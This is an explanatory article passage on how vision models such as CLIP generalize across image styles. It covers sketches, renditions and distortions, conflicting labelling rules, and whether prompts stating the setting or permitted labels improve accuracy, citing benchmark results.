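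Some styles remain hard. The ViT-L/14 model correctly classified 99.9% of PACS photographs and 95.3% of sketches, and 94.1% of OfficeHome's product pictures but only 78.5% of its clipart. On DomainNet, SHED scored 85.8% on photographs, 70.4% on sketches and 21.3% on Quickdraw, a set of simple doodles whose outlines are often incomplete.

Two larger test sets are ImageNet-R, which has artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketches of 1,000. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports zero-shot scores of 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 76.5% on ImageNet-Sketch for its own model, and 96.6% and 77.4% for SigLIP 2, a similar model. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 91.1% and 71.3% for a linear classifier on a network that learned from images without captions.

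Further training can undo some of this. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found that fine-tuning with ERM lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on PACS from 97.0% to 85.2%. CORAL lowered it to 83.2%. Gan and Wei's ERM lost only 0.1 points, so the damage depends on the way the model is fine-tuned. CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its original weights and outputs, reached 96.8%.

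### How much comes from having seen the style?

Sketches are a familiar style to a model that saw millions of drawings in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much this matters by removing the drawings from the training data (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions.

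They then trained classifiers on these labels and applied them to about 200 million web images, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the accepted validation images were correct. This gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets in the same way and trained CLIP models from scratch. The table shows accuracy on the cleaned test sets for training sets of about 57 million images each.

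| Training images | Accuracy on natural images (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point, so the weakness of the model trained only on natural images was specific to renditions. More natural images didn't close the gap. Across training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, that model's accuracy on most rendition sets was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on equally many random web images. By the classifiers' estimate, only 8% to 14% of the random web images were renditions, so a modest share of renditions is enough to raise accuracy on them.

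Photographs do teach something about drawings. With at least 200 classes in each test set, guessing would give at most 0.5%, far below 17.8%.

Training on other visual styles also helps. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models on different mixtures of styles, with training sets of similar size. Accuracy on sketches was 19.5% after training almost entirely on natural images, 30.1% after adding clipart, paintings and other styles but no sketches, and 44.3% when training included sketches of the tested classes. The other styles therefore accounted for less than half of the total gain. Even the diverse mixture failed on Quickdraw.

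Training on sketches of only some classes can reduce accuracy on sketches of the others. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some DomainNet classes to the diverse mixture, accuracy on sketches of the remaining classes was 28.1%, slightly below the 30.1% without any sketches. Replacing them with sketches of objects outside DomainNet's classes raised accuracy to 36.9%. The model had probably learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen drawn. A model that can recognise style can apply a different rule to sketches, but it may learn the wrong rule.

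Training on similar pictures is not enough either. Teterwak and colleagues found that a test picture's similarity to its nearest training picture predicted accuracy only weakly. They could predict accuracy better from how closely the pretrained model already matched the picture to its correct class name. After fine-tuning, CLIPood averaged 84.7% accuracy on well-matched pictures from five benchmarks and 57.1% on poorly matched ones.

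The second group is also harder for a model trained on all the styles, including the test style. That model scored 91.0% on the first group, the well-matched pictures, and 75.8% on the second. CLIPood scored 6.3 points lower than that model on the first group and 18.7 points lower on the second.

### What high accuracy says about the label rule

If one classifier labels 95.3% of sketches correctly, the best possible classifier must do at least as well. The most probable label for a sketch, given the whole picture, therefore has an average probability of at least 0.953. For photographs, the same lower bound is 0.999. On PACS, the full picture nearly determines the recorded label in every style, and a single function of the picture usually predicts it correctly.

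CLIP's accuracy limits how much of CRO's error a label-rule shift can explain. CRO was wrong on 23% of PACS sketches, and CLIP on less than 5%, so at least 18 points of CRO's error can't come from sketches that don't contain enough information to determine their labels. CLIP also compares every picture with the same seven class names, whose meanings it learned from web captions rather than PACS labels. Its accuracy suggests that PACS uses these names for sketches much as the web does.

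A classifier can be highly accurate even when shape alone doesn't determine the label. If a shape always has label A in photographs and label B in sketches, a classifier that uses both shape and style can be right every time. So Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's claim that style partly determines the label in PACS could be true even if CLIP made no errors.

There is some evidence against widespread reversals of this kind. Gan and Wei subtracted each style's average features from the features of its pictures, made a similar correction to the text features, and classified the pictures without fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 84.6% on OfficeHome and from 57.5% to 60.0% on DomainNet. This suggests that a change of style moves the features of many classes in roughly the same direction. If labels often reversed between styles, removing a common shift would be unlikely to help. However, the features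 do not measure only shape, and the correction requires knowing each picture's style.

Success on familiar styles also doesn't guarantee success on a new one. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that are rare even in web data, such as covering a photograph with patches from other images. The labels don't change because the underlying photographs are the same. In a test with 16 classes, one large CLIP-based model correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted images. The table shows its accuracy on three of the distortions, before and after training on distorted images.

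| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patches from other images | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic of small pictures | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The distorted images still contained much of the information about the label, but the original model couldn't use it. The best models in the study matched or beat the best human participants, so the low scores partly reflect how severe the distortions were.

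### Identical inputs with different labels

Training on more data can make unseen styles familiar, but no single answer is correct under two conflicting labelling rules. Suppose two offices receive the same newsletter, which the first always labels spam and the second always labels ordinary mail. A classifier that sees only the message can't tell which office received it. If it always answers spam, its error is 0% in the first office and 100% in the second. If it answers spam with probability p, its error rates are 1 − p and p, which always add up to 100%.

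If such messages make up 10% of the mail in both offices, the two overall error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points, so at least one office has an error rate of 5% or more. More training data would only give a better estimate of how often these messages carry each label in the combined mail. If 70% of them came from the first office, a classifier trained on unlimited data would still label them all A and get every one wrong in the second office.

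In a real example, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 of ImageNet's validation images for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. For 1,894 of them, annotators chose a single label that differed from the original. No classifier can agree with both labels on these images, except where the study treats the two class names as synonyms. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, agreed with the new label on 26.8% of these images, compared with 38.3% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

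EVA-02 had probably learned some of the original annotators' habits. Many of the original labels may be mistakes, but the same limit applies whatever the reason for the conflict. Across all the relabelled images, the new labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4% and left EVA-02's at about 90%. Part of GPT-4o's rise is automatic, because the new scoring accepts any of several labels for some images and any answer for the 4.3% with no valid label.

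Zhu and colleagues prove how much a classifier can gain by also knowing the setting. Let γ be a margin by which the most probable label always beats the second, once we know the input and the setting. Let ε be the probability that two settings, drawn independently for the same input, have different best labels. Then

best error without the setting − best error with it ≥ γ × ε / 2

For the newsletter, where both offices are equally common, γ is 1 and ε is ½. The guaranteed gain is 25 percentage points, while the actual gain is 50.

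With two labels, the actual gain is the margin averaged over all cases, counted as zero wherever knowing the setting doesn't change the answer. In the earlier example, a shape is labelled A with probability 0.9 in photographs and 0.4 in sketches. Knowing the style changes the answer only for sketches, where the margin is 0.2. Half of the pictures are sketches, so accuracy rises by 10 percentage points.

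The bound is zero if one classifier is best in every setting, as Zhu and colleagues assume for PACS. A picture that reveals its own style can make the labelling rule stable. Telling the model the style can then help only if the model doesn't already make full use of the picture. The researchers tested this by adding a short style description, such as "a pencil sketch", to the input of a linear classifier. Accuracy on PACS rose from 91.7% to 93.3% with a small DINOv3 network and from 95.4% to 96.2% with a large one, but stayed at 98.6% with the large CLIP network.

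### Can a prompt supply the setting?

A prompt can state which office received the newsletter, or which labelling rule to apply. The input then includes both the message and the office, so one fixed rule can give the right answer for both offices. This works only if someone knows the office or the rule, and the model uses that information correctly.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, on a sentiment data set in which annotators often disagreed about the same sentence. The model predicted individual annotators' ratings on a five-point scale. Its accuracy was 49.1% from the sentence alone and 90.5% when they added a profile of the annotator, with details such as age and the region where the person grew up.

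The gain from demographic details is surprisingly large. D3G, another method that uses information about the setting, reached only 54.2%. The profiles may identify individual annotators whose habits the model learned in training. The result shows that a text prompt can carry information that resolves conflicting labels, but it may not show how well a short description would work for new annotators.

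A test on Amazon reviews is closer to that situation, because all 1,334 test reviewers were new. The task was to predict a review's star rating, and the prompt included 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%. This gain is small, and it is not very certain because the first figure has an uncertainty of ±1.1 points. It may be hard to tell from how people write how generously they rate.

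*Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning* (2026) reports that adding a phrase about a picture's style to CLIP's text prompts slightly improved accuracy with a ResNet-50 but generally lowered it with two larger networks. The phrase changes the text for every class in the same way, so it gives CLIP no information about which shapes should get a different label in that style.

A list of permitted labels is a more direct instruction. Kisel and colleagues compared prompts that listed all 1,000 ImageNet classes with prompts that let the model answer with any name, which they then matched to the nearest class name. Scored against the original labels, the list raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.9% to 75.4% but lowered that of Qwen3-VL, an open model, from 68.7% to 63.9%. Some of Qwen3-VL's answers were not on the list. When they replaced these with the nearest permitted name, its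 accuracy was 66.7%, still lower than without the list. Both models are older than the best available in late 2026, which may follow long instructions better.

These experiments didn't test whether labelled examples in a prompt can teach a model a new labelling convention for pictures. In principle, such examples should be more informative than a description of style, because they show the rule itself. By the earlier calculation, ten labelled sketches of one shape could be enough to reveal a large change in the rule, if the model gives them more weight than the convention it learned in training.
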